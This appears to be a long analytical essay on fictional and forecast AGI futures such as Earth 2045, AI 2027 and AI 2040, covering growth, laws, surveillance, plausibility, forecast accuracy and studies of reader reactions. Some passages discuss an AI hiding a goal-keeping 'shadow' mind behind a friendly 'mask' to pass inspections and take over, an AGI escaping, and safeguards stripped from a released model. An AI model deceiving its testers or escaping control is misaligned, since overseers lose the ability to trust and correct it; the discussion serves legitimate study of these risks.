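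Any sufficiently capable AI would cause the boom and the job losses, but rivalry partly explains the permit system. In *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander imagines the US growing by 150% a year and China by 100%. After ten years, the ratio of the American economy to China's would be (2.5/2)^10, or about nine, times what it was at the start, and the US could crush its rival. The powers therefore restrict AI-driven industry to monitored economic zones. These limits reassure each power, and they also make permits scarce, which gives them enough value to fund the dividend.

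People outside the two leading powers fare much worse. In the scenario Benzinga reports, the US gives about 4 billion adults in other countries an average of $1,200 a year, rising to $10,000 by 2035. China is excluded because it has its own boom. In 2035 an American adult would receive 100 times as much as an adult in one of these countries. Earth 2045's Trust, by contrast, gives everyone an equal share. Both scenarios have more than one AGI owner, so the difference comes from a choice about who should benefit.

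*Plan A by AI 2040* considers the growth forecast somewhat high and guesses 30–60% a year, under restrictions that would probably be weaker. It also expects a large shock to employment around 2031, earlier than the AI Futures Project does. The strongest objection, covered in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, comes from Krier, a former UK government official. He thinks the model moves far too quickly from AIs that can do a task to robots that are reliable, legal to use and part of how organisations work. The planners reply that he does not address the detailed reasons they have published for expecting fast adoption. Krier's point is still important, because a year's delay in using robots would affect every later year of such rapid growth.

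| Future | Growth | Paid work | Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth 2045 | About 10% a year | Large losses, no figure | Equal shares for everyone on Earth |
| Wood's world | No overall figure | 96% of working-age Americans outside the workforce in 2040 | Citizens' dividends |
| *AI 2040* | Over 80% a year in the US from 2033 | 8% of Americans by 2036–37 | Large American dividend, small payments abroad |
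| Anthropic's extreme case | US GDP 32% larger by 2030 | Nearly 12% unemployment | Investors gain most |

### Laws and loyal assistants

In Earth 2045, people have extensive rights over their data. Websites cannot require personal data for access, and parents own their children's data until the children turn 16. Other laws forbid AIs from deceptively posing as humans and require companies to warn users about seriously addictive AI, much like the warnings on cigarette packets.

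In the timeline, Europe usually regulates data and AI before the US does. Europe passes its data law in 2022 and the US follows in 2024. European rules on identifying AIs come in 2026, a year before the American ones, and the gap is the same for rules on addictive AI. The timeline lists no such laws for China, so a person's rights depend heavily on the bloc they live in. But most of these laws come before any AGI does, and a country could adopt them whether there was one AGI or several.

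Laws could be easier to enforce if several companies own an AGI, but not if those companies act together. In the Big AI scenario by Özcan and colleagues, the EU tries to strengthen data protection, and three dominant American companies jointly threaten to reduce their services or leave. European businesses warn that this could destroy millions of jobs, and the EU gives in. A European AGI, like the one in Earth 2045, would have given the EU an alternative.

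In Earth 2045, personal AIs that must act in their owners' interest spread quickly. A company introduces the idea in 2029, industry groups write standards in 2031, and by the time the EU and US adopt those standards in 2032, almost everyone has such an assistant. Even the very poor can afford one or get one free.

The assistants vary in power, however. When a tenant's assistant negotiates with a landlord's, the landlord's may win because it is more capable, even if both are perfectly loyal. Universal access would protect people from many tricks and mistakes without making them equal. Where the assistants run also matters. The scenario mentions legal standards only in the EU and the US, and an assistant in a surveillance state might have to choose between its owner and the government.

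### Surveillance at home and between rivals

The Earth 2045 scenario doesn't explain what AI contributed to surveillance in China. The obvious mechanism is that AI can watch and interpret millions of recordings without millions of police officers. Any government with such a system could do this, even if no other country had an AGI.

Rivalry adds another reason for surveillance, because each power wants to know whether the others are cheating. In Wood's world, AI monitors for weapons and other forbidden technology, and governments cut off the resources of groups that break the rules. The cryptography that won the public's trust might show that the software works as its makers promised, but it couldn't show that the rules were fair.

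Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* points out that the monitoring in *AI 2040* mainly covers specialised chips such as the H100, which costs about $40,000, and not phones or laptops. Nobody could easily get round this by combining hundreds of ordinary chips, because delays and memory limits make them much less useful together.

Krier objects that equipment for monitoring data centres and the power to shut down most AI training give governments tools for repression. He says the planned checks would catch a country that broke the treaty, but not a government that abused its own citizens. The planners answer that the US government can already inspect data centres and take over companies, and that their plan would let the public and other countries see what the government sees. This is a reasonable answer about AI research, which the plan would make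 public, but it is less reassuring about the power to switch off computers on which almost everyone's income depends.

### Life without a few dominant owners

The Plateau, the most decentralised scenario by Özcan and colleagues, has no AGI, so it shows what widespread AI might do without it. AI progress slows by 2027, and small models run on phones and laptops, adapted to local languages and communities. In the ending "A Bright Winter", AI shares crash but the tools remain available. Doctors learn to check AI advice, creators work with AI instead of losing their jobs to it, and most people have time to adapt.

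The other ending, "Decentralised Mayhem", begins when an American company publishes a capable AI agent with safeguards against misuse. In December 2027, a research group removes the safeguards without weakening the model, and uncensored copies spread online. Criminals use them to attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. Small businesses have to buy protection from AI companies, some of which helped to create the danger. Trust in online news falls, and many older people feel increasingly excluded.

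These outcomes have different causes from those in the rival-AGI scenarios. In the good ending, people adapt because AI stays limited and changes slowly. In the bad ending, the harm comes from how many people can misuse a model, and that number could be large even if only one company made it. Neither ending shows what would happen if AGI itself were as widely available as the AI in these scenarios.

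### Two days in 2045

The contest's "day in the life" stories, each 750 to 1,000 words, had to show someone living under a policy, whereas a timeline can just record that the policy exists. Wood's two stories illustrate this difference well because his timeline covers the same inventions.

In the timeline for 2039, everyone over ten spends at least seven hours a day, 72 days a year, in "vital training" sessions meant to preserve survival skills. In the first story, a young man called Asimov spends his day in one. An AI tutor helps him with mathematics, and then he lights a fire and cooks without modern technology. He enjoys it and is proud of never having to stay late. But people who miss training or perform poorly gradually lose privileges, with less time in virtual worlds, slower travel and slightly less tasty food.

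The timeline leaves out how much power these penalties give the AGI. If it can adjust people's meals and travel to reward good behaviour, it controls much of their lives, however kindly. Asimov, a citizen of this generally happy world, doesn't fully know why he has to take part in the sessions. He wonders whether the AGI uses them to learn from human reactions, but isn't sure he believes this explanation.

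In the second story, Patricia celebrates her 115th birthday with golf and a virtual concert. Her great-grandson has persuaded her to help an AI agent collect memories of her husband, who died in 2003, and the agent has searched her memories while she slept. At the concert, a simulation of her husband appears. She feels joy, fear, excitement and some disgust, and the story ends as he calls her name. In the timeline, realistic simulations of the dead are just a new kind of shared experience. The story raises questions about who may recreate a dead person, and whether a family should do so as a surprise.

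Both stories leave out the economy and the owners. Neither character mentions money, a company or a government, although the dividend must pay for their lives and Wood's political leaders still decide how to use the AGI. Readers never learn who set the penalties for missing training or who keeps a copy of Patricia's memories. Asimov believes that everyone he knows likes the sessions, but readers never meet anyone who has lost privileges and wants to appeal. Both characters also have loving families and excellent health, so their days show little about how common such lives are.

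The stories would hardly change if the world had three AGIs instead of one, because both characters speak only of "the AGI" or "AGI". The stories would show rival owners if Asimov moved to another bloc to escape the training, or if Patricia's memories were on a foreign company's computers.

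## How plausible the scenarios are

A story about a single day in 2045, like those of Asimov and Patricia, can seem real because its details make the day easier to picture, but they don't make it more likely to happen. A reader who calls the story plausible may mean any of several things.

### Possible, consistent and probable

In the weakest sense, a future is plausible if no law of nature or settled fact rules it out. Core Central's supercomputer under the Antarctic is plausible in this sense, since engineers could build it if someone paid for it.

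A stricter sense of plausibility is internal consistency, which requires that the parts of a scenario could all be true together. Suppose that in 2045 AGI can do any job for a few cents an hour, and most people earn good wages in open competition with it. Each claim is possible alone, but they can't both be true unless something stops employers from hiring AGI instead.

In the strictest sense, a plausible future is a probable one. The Future of Life Institute can't have meant this when it called Earth 2045 plausible, because it stated that the scenario's assumptions were not predictions. Some forum commenters thought nobody could satisfy the contest's rules, which is an objection to the scenario's consistency. Others thought the rules could be met but expected something else to happen. An organiser can answer the objection about consistency with one coherent story, but a coherent story doesn't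 show that a future is probable. That takes evidence from trends, track records and the present behaviour of the states and companies involved.

### How detail misleads

The contest's organisers asked for at least two events a year for 23 years, or at least 46 events. If each had a 90% chance of happening, independently of the others, the chance of all 46 happening would be 0.9^46, or about 0.8%.

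The events in a good timeline depend on one another. A treaty makes the inspections that follow it much more likely, so the true figure could be well above 0.8%, though never above the probability of the least likely event. But 90% is generous. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly true and 23 failed, a success rate of 48%. The report may favor bold predictions over safe ones, but it looks only a year ahead. At that rate, even a list of ten independent events would have only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of being entirely right.

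People often rate two events together as more likely than one of them alone, a mistake that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983 as the conjunction fallacy. In one experiment, they asked some professional forecasters how likely the US and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations. They asked others how likely the Soviet Union was to invade Poland and the two powers then to suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates, even though any future with both events includes a suspension. The invasion provided a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

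Readers can mistake a more convincing story about rival AGIs for a more probable one. In Peace Through Prophecy, a treaty follows a near-war between the US and China, while Earth 2045 doesn't state a cause for its treaty. The explained treaty is more convincing, but a treaty after a near-war can't be more probable than a treaty for any reason.

Scenario writers can fairly reply that they rarely claim every detail will come true. With 46 events at 90% each, a writer should expect about 41 to happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues call their story one of many possible futures and compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go. The 0.8% chance that all 46 events happen is therefore much more a reason for readers to doubt a whole timeline than a criticism of its writer.

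The reply doesn't help with the few claims on which everything else depends. In Earth 2045, these include the five premises about control, such as that owners can direct their AGIs and stop newcomers. Even if each premise independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true would be only about 33% (0.8^5).

### Earth 2045's first six years

Ten entries in the Earth 2045 timeline fall between 2021 and 2026, so events can now be compared with them.

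| Year | Entry | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Major US AI legislation, with research funding and soft regulation | The National AI Initiative Act became law in January 2021 | Right |
| 2022 | Data ownership laws in the EU | Strong data rights, but not ownership | Partly right |
| 2023 | First signatory of the Windfall Clause | No known signatory | Wrong |
| 2024 | Data ownership laws in the US | No comprehensive national law | Wrong |
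| 2024 | A standard that lets vehicles of different makes communicate | Several standards, none universal | Unclear |
| 2024 | A well-funded international AI research centre in the EU | The EU opened an AI Office, which is a regulator | Wrong |
| 2025 | All major US and UK AI groups have signed the Windfall Clause | No known signatory | Wrong |
| 2025 | The Windfall Trust starts up | An organisation of that name exists, but pays no basic income | Partly right |
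| 2026 | EU rules on telling AIs from humans | The AI Act's disclosure duty applies from August | Right |
| 2026 | Massive income redistribution in China | No programme on that scale | Wrong |

That makes two right, two partly right, five wrong and one too vague to judge. Some verdicts are debatable. The EU's main data law, the General Data Protection Regulation, took effect in 2018, before the institute wrote the scenario. It lets people see, correct, delete and move their data, and a later law gives them access to data from their connected devices. The scenario's provision makes data a person's property, which neither law does. In the US, several states have passed privacy laws, but Congress has not passed a general one.

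The score shows how far events have diverged from this particular route to 2045. It is weak evidence of the institute's skill at forecasting, because the institute didn't offer the timeline as a forecast. The two correct entries are ordinary laws of a kind governments were already discussing in 2019. Most of the incorrect entries required somebody to give up a lot of money, whether AI companies pledging their future profits, China redistributing income or Europe paying for a research centre.

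Some of the missing events are also needed for later ones. The European centre is the scenario's third owner, and the Windfall Clause funds the trust. Both could still come about several years late, but they would then have to catch up with AI that had kept advancing.

### The Turing test, three years early

In the 2028 entry, a Google DeepMind agent passes "a challenging Turing test" in public. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* reports 2025 results from a version in which each judge talks to both a person and a machine. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was instructed to behave like a human, judges picked it over the real person 73% of the time. They picked Meta's LLaMa-3.1, given the same instructions, 56% of the time, which was not significantly different from an even split.

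Whether this fulfils the entry depends on what counts as challenging. The conversations lasted five minutes, whereas Ray Kurzweil's public bet that a machine will pass by 2029 requires each judge to question each candidate for two hours. In the 2025 experiment, judges mistook ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, for the human 23% of the time, compared with 21% for GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o is vastly more capable. A short test therefore seems to measure a convincing manner at least as much as general intelligence.

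The technology arrived three years early on a loose reading of the scenario, but on a strict reading the question is still open, with two years to go. Either way, the scenario's technical dates have held up better than its political ones. The institute's timeline placed most of the safeguards before the powerful AI, but by 2026 AI had reached or passed the technical milestones while many of those safeguards were missing.

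### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is easier to score because its writers wanted others to check it, and several people have. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the speed of real progress with the speed in the story. A score of 100% means progress is on schedule, and 50% means it is half as fast. Overall, 2025 scored about 65%, and most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. If progress continued at 65%, an event that the story places 21 months after publication would happen after 32 months. The takeoff that fills 2027 in the story would then run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

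The results behind the average vary widely. Kokotajlo and colleagues had predicted a score of 85% on a programming benchmark by mid-2025, and the best model got 74.5%. They expected the leading company's revenue to reach a rate of $18 billion a year, and OpenAI's reached about $20 billion. The gap between the top American companies was about zero to two months, rather than the three to nine in the story, which matters a good deal to whether one company will own the only AGI.

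The result also depends on the method of averaging. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which was mostly growing as expected. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred to average whole categories because they thought computing power was a weaker indicator of AI's abilities. They were grading their own predictions, but this choice gave them the lower figure.

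In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its estimate of real AI progress to roughly 70–90% of the pace predicted in the story. It also judged the story clearly wrong about China, whose government was supposed to have merged its AI projects by mid-2026. The graders aren't experts on the country, but thought they would have heard if this had happened. In the story, OpenBrain is secure against criminal gangs and disloyal employees by this point. The graders doubted that real American companies deserved the same rating, because they were not secure against their own AI agents.

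Outside checks have produced broadly similar results. In *AI 2027 Tracker*, the consultant Johannes Haus divides the story into 66 testable claims and gives each a status, such as "ahead" or "behind", with evidence for and against. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026), Haus put real progress at about 70% of the predicted pace until late 2026. MIT Technology Review itself found the story largely right about AI companies' revenue, data-centre spending, electricity use, and the ability of AI to write code and hack. The story wrongly predicted a 30% rise in the stock market and a protest of 10,000 people in Washington.

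James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute told the magazine that the predictions about the models had been good but those about their effects on society and the economy had been wrong. Earth 2045 was produced with very different aims, but it was also more accurate about technology than about how people would respond to it. How good or bad a world of rival AGIs would be depends mostly on those responses, which both sets of predictions got wrong.

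The scores also cover only the early part of the scenario. The Chinese theft of Agent-2, the discovery that Agent-4 is misaligned and the committee's vote all come in 2027. Several of these events happen in secret, so outsiders might not know whether the real equivalents had occurred. Later checks would be even harder if companies stopped releasing their best models, which they may do if the models become more valuable for internal research than for sale. The scenario's success so far is a good reason to take its forecast of fast progress seriously, but only weak support for its two endings.

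### Whether there would be three powers

The 2019 scenario has three owners of roughly equal strength. This requires China to want AGI, Europe to be able to build it, and neither to fall too far behind the US.

The evidence on China's intentions is mixed. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers four interpretations of Chinese policy and concludes that the truth is a messy combination of them. AGI is rising on the Chinese government's list of priorities, but it isn't the guiding aim of China's AI community as it is in Silicon Valley, and may never be. This is consistent with the fact that the merger of Chinese AI companies predicted in *AI 2027* hasn't happened.

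A country could still acquire AGI without making it a national goal, by staying close behind the leader. In August, the AI Futures Project cited an analysis that put China about seven months behind the US on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one scale. It also estimated, with some uncertainty, that China still had around 12% of the world's AI computing power. A Chinese AGI could therefore follow an American one quickly, but it would match it only if progress were slow enough and China had enough chips to run it on a similar scale.

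The premise is least plausible for Europe. The Centre for Future Generations, in its study with RAND, found that European companies' models were 6 to 12 months behind the best. That lag looks little worse than China's, but it understates Europe's disadvantage, because a follower can often reproduce last year's results cheaply once the leaders have shown what works, and because it doesn't measure the capacity to run an AGI for a whole continent. The study found that Europe hosts only 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, less than half of China's estimated share. European AI companies also attract little of the world's AI funding, pay much more for electricity than American ones and employ few of the most sought-after researchers.

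The researchers reviewed about 300 publications, all in English, and finished in November 2025, so their figures are about a year old. They concluded that Europe risks having to choose between deep dependence on foreign AI and economic and strategic decline. They mainly recommend that the president of the European Commission order a report on how to prepare. Europe could conceivably own an AGI equal to its rivals' by 2041, when the Earth 2045 treaty takes effect, but it would have to change course soon. The institute's scenario gives Europe a head start by including a 2024 research centre that the EU didn't build.

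The idea of a balance between the powers has some support. According to CNAS, an AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because its owner would have to put it to valuable uses at a reasonable cost, which might sometimes be unworkable. The leading owner might thus fail to turn its technical advantage into power before others caught up. In May 2026 the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. This very small step makes a treaty between AGI owners slightly less far-fetched.

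CNAS also recommends that the US run an exercise to test how it might stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to copy or steal the technology if China develops it first. This advice suggests that at least some strategists would not calmly accept a rival's AGI. An uneasy balance is possible, but the powers would have to reach it while each was considering how to stop its rivals from developing AGI.

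Three equal blocs look improbable on this evidence. If present trends roughly continued, several American companies would be within a month or two of one another, Chinese companies would be somewhat further behind, and Europe would mostly buy from others. That future would also be multipolar, but the closest rivals would be under the same government. A few years of rapid change could make this forecast wrong, particularly if the US shared its systems with European allies or Chinese companies solved their chip shortage.

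### Whether 2045 is too late

When the institute chose its dates, AGI by 2040 seemed early to many people. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in 2025 that when the EU negotiated its current budget, it had expected AI to approach human reasoning only around 2050. She now expected this to happen in 2026.

Some forecasters have since moved to even earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They also give a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, AI will be able to outperform top experts at virtually all tasks. Such an AI would come close to meeting Anna Yelizarova's strict definition of AGI for the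 contest, at least for mental work.

Their main reason is that METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's own contribution to the speed of progress is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. This is compatible with the earlier score of 70–90%, which measures the overall pace since publication rather than a single, very recent effect.

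The exact year is unreliable. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Newsroom America reports that METR's analysis depended heavily on evidence from Anthropic, much of it redacted or based on staff estimates. People can also misjudge how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR trial, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Those programmers used much weaker tools than people have now, but better tools don't necessarily stop people from misjudging their own speed.

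The forecasts have also moved back and forth. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* records that Kokotajlo's median date was 2028 in April 2025, around 2030 in November 2025, and the end of 2030 in January 2026. By November 2026, he and his colleagues again considered 2027 the likely year for a superhuman AI researcher. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they now think has occurred. They suggest several explanations for the model's failure but haven't settled on one. Such a bad failure is a reason to doubt the model's next date, though it failed by underestimating AI.

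Others made the same mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of events. He found that the general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world affairs, had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months usually took six to 18. The Forecasting Research Institute is more cautious than Lifland and colleagues about what comes next. It gives a 26% chance of an unusually fast year of AI development, driven by automated research, by the end of 2027, according to Newsroom America.

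AGI by 2040 therefore looks much more probable than it did when the Future of Life Institute chose the date, even if forecasts for 2027 prove several years too early. The contest's assumption that the world will still be familiar in 2045 is harder to defend. If AGI arrives in 2028, people in 2045 will have lived with it for 17 years, which easily satisfies the contest's rule of at least five. But the same three powers will have had to stay in balance, without a catastrophe, for all 17. In the forum commenter's calculation, growth becomes explosive about six years after AGI, which would now be around 2034, 11 years before the stories begin. A writer who wanted to keep the contest's world would need something like the delay in *AI 2040*.

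### What entrants thought of their own worlds

Some of the strongest doubts about the contest worlds came from their creators. Michael Vassar, the main writer of Hall of Mirrors, told the Future of Life Institute that it was "extremely contrived" for AGI to develop even as fast as it does in his story and for people to handle it carefully enough to survive. He thought the society he described was more than 70% likely, and perhaps more than 80% likely, to fall apart well before reaching that point. If it got there, he expected it to last quite a long time unless its one AGI, Siren, escaped.

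Vassar wanted the science, economics and politics of his world to make sense and fit together, and he tried to leave out surprising strokes of luck with less than about a 10% chance. This is a sensible way to keep each event believable, but it does little to make the whole scenario likely. Three independent strokes of luck at 10% each would occur together once in a thousand times.

Vassar expected humanity to survive mainly because AGI would arrive more slowly than in his story, which is now harder to believe. In the story, set in 2045, Siren is the only AI that can do important original mathematics, but AI systems were already doing this in 2026. Siren's makers also keep it in strict isolation, and Vassar thought that releasing it would end the world almost immediately. Real companies sell access to their most capable public models, so they are not taking the precaution that made him think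 people could survive an AGI.

Mako Yass, who wrote To Light, published his doubts about the story separately. In the story, tests read an AI's expectations directly. Yass warned that an AI might prepare for such tests by building a large "mask" mind that sincerely believed itself friendly, and hiding a small "shadow" mind that kept the original goal and took over after release. Inspectors who examined random parts of the system would nearly always find the mask. Yass didn't know how to prevent this.

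He argued that the tests could be useful anyway, because they would only have to catch some dangerous systems to frighten governments into cooperating. This is a fair reason to use the tests as an alarm, but it doesn't show that they can prove a system is safe, and the alliance in his story eventually has to trust the AGI it builds. An alliance formed because the tests had exposed several dangerous AIs might also trust the tests too much when the next AI passed.

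Yass was less serious about another part of his timeline, in which an international convention agrees on how to combine everyone's wishes after one week of relaxed discussion. He admitted that the line made him laugh whenever he reread it. He didn't expect it to happen that way, but he kept the line because he did not want to write a prophecy of endless conflict that might help to fulfil itself.

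## How readers' reactions are gathered and what they show

Mako Yass kept a line he found laughable because he thought a story could influence its readers. Organisations that publish scenarios about AGI also hope to influence readers, and they have mostly learned what readers think by inviting anyone to reply. This is cheap and can bring in excellent criticism, but the people who reply are rarely typical. Surveys and experiments can reach a wider public, although no published experiment seems to have tested Earth 2045, a contest world or *AI 2027* itself.

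### Open invitations to respond

The Future of Life Institute asked the public to comment on the contest's 20 finalists before the judges chose the winners. Its timetable scheduled the comment period for 15 May to 15 June 2022. Wagner, one of the finalists, publicised the request on a forum in early June and recommended four worlds to start with, including his own. At least two of the people who replied had also entered the contest.

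Each finalist's answers to the prompts could run to 3,750 words and its two stories to a combined 2,000, so the 20 entries could total 115,000 words, the length of a fairly long novel, not counting the timelines. Most people probably read a few entries that somebody had recommended. The institute could learn from their comments which ideas were attractive or confusing, but couldn't use them to rank all 20 worlds fairly. It is unclear whether the institute published the comments or a summary of them, or how much the judges considered them.

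The institute's podcast series *Imagine a World* asked listeners whether they would want to live in the worlds it described. The question served more to prompt reflection than to poll listeners, since a podcast doesn't record their answers. Listeners heard about each world from its creators, who had good reason to present it favorably, though some, like Michael Vassar, were frank about their doubts. The answer also depends on whose life a listener imagines. The world of *AI 2040*, for instance, looks much better from the US than from most other countries.

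A much larger collection of reactions came from an online survey that accompanied *Life 3.0*, a book by the physicist Max Tegmark, another of the institute's founders. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) presents answers from the first 14,866 people to take it. Respondents said when they thought AI would outperform people at all intellectual tasks and whether that would be good. They also said whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether an AI helper should be conscious, what a future civilisation should strive for, and whether life should spread into space. Finally, they chose their preferred society from the book's 12 scenarios. The institute showed the results as charts and planned to update them regularly, so the percentages changed as more people took part.

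A random sample of 14,866 people would have a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, but this sample consisted of volunteers, many of whom presumably knew of the book or the institute. If the public were evenly divided about superintelligence, but people who want it were three times as likely to take the survey, the result would be 75% in favour however many people answered.

The descriptions of the scenarios may also have influenced the choice between them. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises each in about a line. In the Libertarian Utopia, people and superintelligences coexist peacefully thanks to property rights. In the Benevolent Dictator scenario, an AI enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. The word "utopia" is favourable, and the second summary includes other people's approval, so respondents who would hate such a life have to disagree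 with the description to say so. With 12 options, a scenario could also come first with less than 9% of the votes.

The AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario to *AI 2027*, at least $250 for changing its researchers' minds about an important forecast, and $100 for finding an error. Kokotajlo and colleagues report that almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. Their round-up of reactions from that period describes one new rival scenario, in which a stock-market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade.

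Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed that this could happen. They had left such shocks out because each was unlikely on its own, with perhaps a 30% chance. But if three independent shocks each have a 30% chance, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Any story made up of the most likely next steps omits surprises even when at least one is probable, and the rival scenario drew attention to this weakness.

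The invitation also produced specific objections. Max Harms, for example, thought the story was too quick to assume a single leading American company. Kokotajlo and colleagues answered that even a lead of a few months would become a large gap in capability. But their later grading found the top American companies closer together than in the story, so Harms's objection has held up well. One good objection can be more useful to a forecaster than thousands of votes, but it doesn't show how many readers agree.

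Some sceptics accepted the project's offer of a bet. Jan Kulveit will win $100 if *AI 2027* turns out less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, and will otherwise pay $800. To expect a profit, he must think there is less than a one-in-nine chance that the new forecast will do at least as well as the old one. Bets measure what people expect separately from what they want, because people can bet on an outcome they dread. They are much less useful for learning about the public, since few people will risk $800 on an AI scenario.

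### A survey of hopes and fears

Representative surveys can reach people who would never visit a website about AGI. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) reports on an online survey of 1,078 people, weighted to match the UK population. The 85% of respondents who had heard of AI read eight one-sentence claims about what it might do. Four expressed common hopes and four the matching fears. Respondents scored each claim from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited) and also rated how likely it was to come true. The figures below cover six of the eight claims and count only scores of 1–3 and 8–10.

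| AI might... | Excited | Concerned | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 29% | 13% | 48% | 5% |
| Strengthen our military with smarter weapons | 17% | 34% | 42% | 7% |
| Replace the need for humans in jobs and relationships | 8% | 51% | 35% | 12% |
| Let computers become more powerful than us | 7% | 45% | 30% | 16% |
| Let us live forever | 25% | 21% | 19% | 28% |
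| Become the perfect friend | 11% | 30% | 18% | 26% |

Of the eight claims, the one about military power is the closest to a story of rival AGIs. Respondents thought it the second most likely, but twice as many were concerned about it as were excited, even though it described the power as "ours". Slightly more respondents were excited than concerned about living forever, but few believed it would happen. Asking only how likely the claims were, or only how people felt about them, would have given a very different impression of both.

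Aspirational scenarios can worry readers, as the reaction to the "perfect friend" shows. Cave and colleagues wrote the claim as a hope, but most people with strong feelings about it were concerned. The researchers suggest that people recognised a less pleasant situation behind the cheerful wording. Readers of a contest world might likewise see a threat in something its creators meant as a benefit, such as Core Central's friendly Avatars.

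The survey put concern and excitement at opposite ends of one scale, so a person who felt both strongly could only choose the middle. The claim about replacing humans also combined jobs, relationships and socialising, which Cave and colleagues acknowledge as an oversight. And a one-sentence claim leaves out who owns the AI, which might matter most to a reader of a rival-AGI scenario.

About 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some blamed companies or politicians, some thought nobody could stop technology, and one wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" The Future of Life Institute wanted its contest to help people steer towards a good future, but an attractive story about 2045 may only entertain someone who feels powerless.

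### Scenarios written by the public

Researchers can also ask people to write scenarios instead of reacting to them. For *Anticipating Impacts*, Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023) recruited 156 people in the EU, divided equally among news consumers, technology developers and content creators. Each wrote a story of about 300 words, set five years in the future, about how generative AI could harm the news environment. Participants all received the same information about the technology and had to include a setting, characters and a plot. The researchers paid a £2 bonus for the best tenth of the stories, judged on creativity, detail, believability and plausibility. They analysed 119 of the stories.

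This method can reveal harms that a survey's designers would not have listed. It can also show which harms developers think of but ordinary readers don't, because the three groups' instructions differed only in the kind of main character required. It can't show how worried people are, because the task required a harmful outcome. The worldbuilding contest had the opposite bias, since it required a good outcome. People with the same outlook could therefore write gloomy stories about news and hopeful ones about AGI.

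A later method uses a language model to write the stories. *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024) prompts the model for a 300-word story about harm from generative AI in the US in 2029, with no solutions and no comment on what the story means. The model then rewrites the story with a transparency rule from the EU's AI Act in force, and people rate both versions. Comparing their ratings can show whether the rule seems to reduce the harm. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses the same kind of rewriting on a larger scale, with measures such as a law requiring publishers to provide tools that identify AI-generated articles.

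Researchers could do the same with Earth 2045 by giving some readers a version with the treaty between the three powers and others a version without it. Any difference in their reactions would be due to the rewriting, but not necessarily to the treaty alone. A model may rewrite the story as if treaties work and make the characters happier throughout, which would improve readers' opinion of a treaty that would fail in practice.

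### Whether reading a scenario changes minds

To find out whether a scenario changes readers' views, researchers need to compare them with similar people who read something else. Field (2025) did this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by randomly assigning AI experts one of four readings. One was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which Field chose as a vivid scenario of the near future, and another was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention AGI. Before and after reading, the experts rated nine statements, including one about whether people could always turn off a badly behaved AI.

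Concern rose slightly, but not enough to rule out chance, and the scenario had much the same effect as the news article. Only 87 of the 111 experts reached the final questions, about 22 for each reading, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The comments suggest that some experts disliked the scenario form itself. One complained of "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to predicting the future by extending lines on a graph.

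People outside the field may be equally hard to influence when the subject is their own job. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment in which three groups of Americans read that AI able to threaten a wide range of jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a fourth group read no date. Even the nearest date made little difference to their worries. The survey ran in March 2024, when AI was much weaker, so people might find an early date easier to believe today.

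Other readings have changed some opinions in a single sitting. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards, these readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was extremely strong, with the data about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they hadn't. For safety testing, the ratio was about 37.

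However, the same articles did not change opinions about AI replacing workers, and their effect on opinions about whether people might lose control of AI was inconclusive. A text can make readers feel worse about AI without convincing them of its main argument. The safety result is weaker than it looks because Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order. If the later questions invited more pessimistic answers, some of the change would have appeared even if people had read nothing.

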